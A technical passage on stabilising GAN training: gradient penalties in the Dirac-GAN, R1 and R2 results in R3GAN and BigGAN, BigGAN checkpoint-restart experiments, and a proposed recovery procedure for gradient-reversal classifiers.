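A gradient penalty damps the rotation through the discriminator alone. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, explain the effect with the Dirac-GAN, whose generator outputs a number θ that should be zero and whose discriminator gives an input x the score φx. The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

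f(θ, φ) = −log(1 + e^(−θφ)) − log 2

Near the solution at θ = φ = 0, a simultaneous step is approximately

θ⁺ = θ − ½ηφ

φ⁺ = φ + ½ηθ

If θ is positive, φ rises, and a positive φ pushes θ down towards zero. But φ keeps rising until θ reaches zero, which is the correct value, so the discriminator's slope is steepest at that point and pushes the generator past it. The same thing then happens on the other side. Even a generator that starts at zero will move away if φ is not zero, because nothing pulls φ back to zero.

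The penalty supplies that pull. It charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its score with respect to its input. Here the slope is φ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)φ², and the discriminator's step becomes

φ⁺ = φ + η·(½θ − γφ)

The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are then −γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1). The last column below shows the factor by which each step multiplies the distance from the solution in the long run, at η = 0.1.

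| γ | Eigenvalues | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 0.996 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.950 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 0.997 |

A weak penalty turns the outward spiral into a slow inward one. At γ = 1, the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training again, because it keeps φ so close to zero that the generator gets little gradient.

The penalty must favour a discriminator slope of zero, because a slope of 1, which WGAN-GP's penalty favours, keeps pushing the generator even when it is already right. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, and that separate learning rates for the two players do not make the Dirac-GAN converge without a penalty. Adding random noise to the real and generated points does make it converge. Noise of standard deviation σ gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with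 weight γ = σ²/2.

Image GANs can have the same problem. Realistic images may occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. The discriminator's score can then be the same for all real images but still change in directions that lead off the surface, and this slope pushes generated images off it.

Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple penalties on the discriminator's average squared slope, R1 at real images and R2 at generated ones. They proved that with either penalty, training that starts close enough to a solution converges if the steps are small enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. In their experiments on ImageNet and on 1024 × 1024 photographs of faces, GANs without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while R1 kept training stable.

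For a linear adversary in gradient reversal, the slope of its output with respect to the features is its weight vector w, so a gradient penalty is weight decay on the adversary. The penalty should limit the reversed gradient, whose size is at most λ‖w‖, but the GAN experiments do not test this use. Too strong a penalty could keep the adversary from finding the attribute.

### Penalties in R3GAN and BigGAN

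A guarantee that applies close to a solution may not help at the start of training. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) showed this in work on R3GAN. The researchers trained a small GAN on StackedMNIST, which contains 1,000 equally common kinds of image, using either the original GAN loss or a relativistic loss. The relativistic loss compares the discriminator's score for each generated image with its score for a real one. The last column measures how far the mix of generated images was from the real mix, so lower is better.

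| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image generated | Divergence from the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Varying the penalty weight γ between 0.1 and 100 did not stop the runs with R1 alone from diverging. In these runs, the discriminator's gradients exploded on generated images. R1 penalises the discriminator's gradients only at real images. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so R1 barely limits the gradients on them. Adding R2, which applies the same penalty at generated images, stopped the divergence. With the relativistic loss as well, the generator produced the kinds of image it had been missing.

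R3GAN also uses a β1 of zero and no normalisation layers. Huang and colleagues report that training often failed without the penalty, with normalisation layers, or with momentum and a higher learning rate. After full training on 256 × 256 photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They did not test it on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels or on text-to-image generation.

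In BigGAN, an R1 penalty with γ = 10 prevented collapse but reduced the Inception Score by 45%. The weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse, γ = 1, still reduced it by 20%. It is unclear why the penalty harmed BigGAN but not R3GAN, because the two differ in loss, architecture and data. Gradient clipping did not stabilise BigGAN, although it greatly improved SGDA in Gorbunov and colleagues' smaller GANs.

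### Restarting BigGAN before a collapse

BigGAN's developers also tried to rescue collapsed runs. They trained on ImageNet using Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999. With the full design, runs collapsed after about 165,000 steps on average, and image quality went from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. They restored checkpoints from 10,000 or 20,000 steps before the collapse, changed one part of the training, and continued.

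| Change after restoring the checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise either or both learning rates | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the discriminator's rate only | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's rate only | Collapse came later, sometimes by over 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse |
| Take more discriminator steps per generator step | No effect, or a delay with the same loss of progress |
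| Increase momentum | Immediate collapse |
| Other changes to β1 and β2, or resetting the momentum vectors | Usually no difference |
| Freeze the generator | The discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3 |

The runs had become fragile well before the images got worse. Doubling both learning rates does not normally destabilise training at the start, but it caused an immediate collapse when training resumed from these checkpoints. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the visible failure may therefore be too late, and continuing from it with the same settings is likely to lead to another failure.

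The freezing experiments show why the discriminator has to keep learning. When it stops, the generator can raise the discriminator's loss without limit, as an encoder can against a fixed adversary under gradient reversal. However, giving the discriminator a higher relative learning rate or more steps did not fix the problem, so slow discriminator learning was not the only cause.

This also suggests why a collapsed GAN does not recover by itself. The run has left the region from which training leads to a good solution. Once the generator has moved far from realistic images, the discriminator's gradient may no longer point back towards them. The generator has no separate task loss to bring it back, and it keeps moving while the discriminator lags behind.

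The developers do not report lowering both learning rates together, which is a possible remedy. Resetting the average gradient m could not have helped, because with β1 = 0 it is just the current gradient. They do not say whether they also reset v.

Memorisation may have contributed to the collapses. The same kind of GAN stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on a dataset of 292 million images, far more than ImageNet has. But dropout in the discriminator, which should make memorising harder, prevented collapse but made the images worse. The developers let the runs collapse and kept checkpoints from just before they did.

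A classifier trained with gradient reversal should be easier to rescue, because it has a task loss of its own. The mechanisms described so far suggest the following procedure, which the BigGAN experiments do not test:

1. Restore a checkpoint from before the features began to grow, not just from before the task loss rose. If none exists, set λ to zero and train until the task loss recovers.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary until its loss stops falling.
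3. Correct the setting that the diagnostic tests identified.
4. Reset Adam's averages and step counter, then unfreeze the encoder and raise λ gradually from zero.
5. Stop raising λ if the adversary's loss climbs above chance or the features start growing again.
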